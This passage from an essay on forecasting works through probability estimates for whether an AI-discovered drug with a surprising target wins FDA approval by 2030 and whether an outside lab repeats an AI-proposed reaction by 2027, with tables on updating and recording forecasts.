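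Very fast drug development is still possible. Mprosevir's developers needed only three and a half years from finding the candidate to completing the trials. In April 2026, the FDA approved the drug orforglipron 50 days after its maker applied. *FDA approves first new molecular entity under National Priority Voucher Program* (Wonder, 2026) calls this the fastest approval of a new molecule since 2002. Even a drug that matched both times would need to exist as a candidate by about May 2027. Most diseases also progress too slowly for trials as short as those for Covid-19.

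### Imagining that the forecast has failed

A forecaster should compare a number with a cruder estimate before settling on it. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs by October 9, a pace of about 60 a year, or 240 in four years. In the analysis that found 24 drugs with AI-discovered targets, about 1 percent of drugs in development were AI-discovered. If AI-discovered drugs made up the same share of approvals, and one in ten of them were surprising, the chance of at least one surprising approval in four years would be 21 percent. This estimate is too high because most AI-discovered drugs were still in early trials, but it suggests that 11 percent isn't absurdly low.

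The next step is a pre-mortem, imagining that the FDA has approved a qualifying drug by January 2031. The most likely explanation would be that a treatment for cancer or a rare disease went almost straight from Phase II to accelerated approval. Recursion's REC-4881, for an inherited disease that causes bowel polyps, is the kind of drug that might take this route. It reduced patients' polyps by a median of 43 percent in 13 weeks, though in only 12 patients and without a placebo group. The guess that 15 percent of successes finish in time may therefore be too low.

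The 10 percent forecast could also turn out to be much too high. The specialists might always say they would have thought of the idea, or nobody might convene a panel. A one in five chance of having no panel would cut 11 percent to 9. The two possible errors would shift the forecast in opposite directions, so 10 percent is a sensible final figure.

### A reaction that chemists can test in weeks

A similar question in chemistry is whether, by the end of 2027, an outside laboratory will repeat a new reaction that AI proposed and that at least three of five specialists say they would not have proposed. For a new material, outsiders would also have to examine the samples, as the A-Lab case showed.

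Molecule.one's project with Google took 31 days from start to finish. Suppose six laboratories each run one such project a month. After setting aside the last month for outside checks, they can complete about 72 projects by the end of 2027. These inputs are guesses too:

- 30 percent of projects produce a new reaction that works.
- 5 percent of those reactions surprise the panel. Neither of Molecule.one's two documented projects clearly would have.
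- An outside laboratory repeats 60 percent of the surprising ones in time.

Each project then has a chance of 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.9 percent, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.991⁷² = 0.48

The projects' chances of success would be correlated, because the laboratories would use similar models with similar weaknesses. If all the projects share a true success rate that is equally likely to be 1.7 or 0.1 percent, the estimated chance falls to 39 percent. A reasonable forecast is 40 percent by the end of 2027. On the same assumptions, the chance passes 50 percent in autumn 2028 and reaches about 62 percent by the end of 2030.

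Ignoring the deadline, each of the forty Phase II drugs has about a 1.4 percent chance of winning approval and passing the surprise test, compared with 0.9 percent for each chemistry project. The reaction's forecast date is still earlier because a laboratory can finish a dozen attempts in a small fraction of the time one drug trial takes. The drug forecast would probably not pass 50 percent until around 2035, when most of the forty will have succeeded or failed.

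The chemistry forecast is also easier to correct. After six months, the forecaster will know whether laboratories are running six projects a month. If they are running two, the estimate should fall even if all the projects go well.

### Updating the forecast

When news arrives, a forecaster can update the input it affects and redo the calculation. The table shows how different kinds of news would affect the 11 percent from the drug calculation. The new inputs, like the original ones, are judgments.

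| News | What changes | New result |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approves zasocitinib | Approval goes from 95% to 100%, but the surprise test stays at 1% | 11% |
| AI proves another famous conjecture | Nothing | 11% |
| Rentosertib's trial stops for safety reasons | Its chance falls to zero | 10% |
| The FDA agrees to judge rentosertib on its Chinese trial | US approval by 2030 goes from 2% to 20% | 21% |
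| A Phase II drug with a surprising target gets a clear path to accelerated approval | Its chance goes from 0.21% to 30% | 37% |

Zasocitinib's approval will probably get the most news coverage of the five, but it should barely change this forecast. Approval was already likely under the model, and it would be weak evidence about whether AI can find drugs that specialists wouldn't.

When news doesn't fit a single input, a forecaster can convert the forecast into odds and multiply them by the ratio of the news's probability if the event will happen to its probability if it won't. A forecast of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. If several AI drug companies announce strong Phase II results without publishing the data, the ratio might be only 1.5, because companies also make such announcements about drugs that later fail. The new odds would be 1.5 to 9, or 14 percent. A ratio of 3 would raise the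 forecast to 25 percent.

The forecast should also fall if there is no news. If it is still 10 percent in the middle of 2030, it is probably out of date. By July of that year, a drug not yet under review would need a decision in less than the six months zasocitinib's priority review should take to be approved in time. If no suitable drug is under review by then, the forecast should be about 1 percent. Until then, it is enough to update the forecast every three months and whenever a listed drug gets a trial result or an FDA decision.

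### Writing it down

For others to score a forecast, its record must include the exact question, the probability, the date of the forecast and the name of whoever will judge the outcome. The date is easy to forget. Manifold's *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* stood at 30 percent at one point. No such drug won approval, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.09 whatever its date, but 30 percent would have been far easier to defend in January 2025 than in December.

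It also helps to record forecasts that resolve early. Nobody can score the main drug forecast as a no until January 2031, but some of its inputs will be settled much sooner.

| Forecast made on December 5, 2026 | Probability | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approves zasocitinib by June 30, 2027 | 93% | The FDA's list of new drugs |
| An outside laboratory repeats a surprising reaction that AI proposed by December 31, 2027 | 40% | A published report and five chemists |
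| GB-0895's two Phase III trials finish enrolling patients by June 30, 2028 | 60% | The company's announcement or the trial registry |
| The FDA approves a surprising AI-discovered drug by December 31, 2030 | 10% | The FDA's list and five specialists in the disease |

Each revision should go on a new line with its date and reason, and the old number should stay visible. The last forecast in the table will score 0.01 if the answer is no and 0.81 if it is yes. If it is yes, the saved inputs will show whether the mistake was in the number of drugs, the time they needed or the specialists' verdict.
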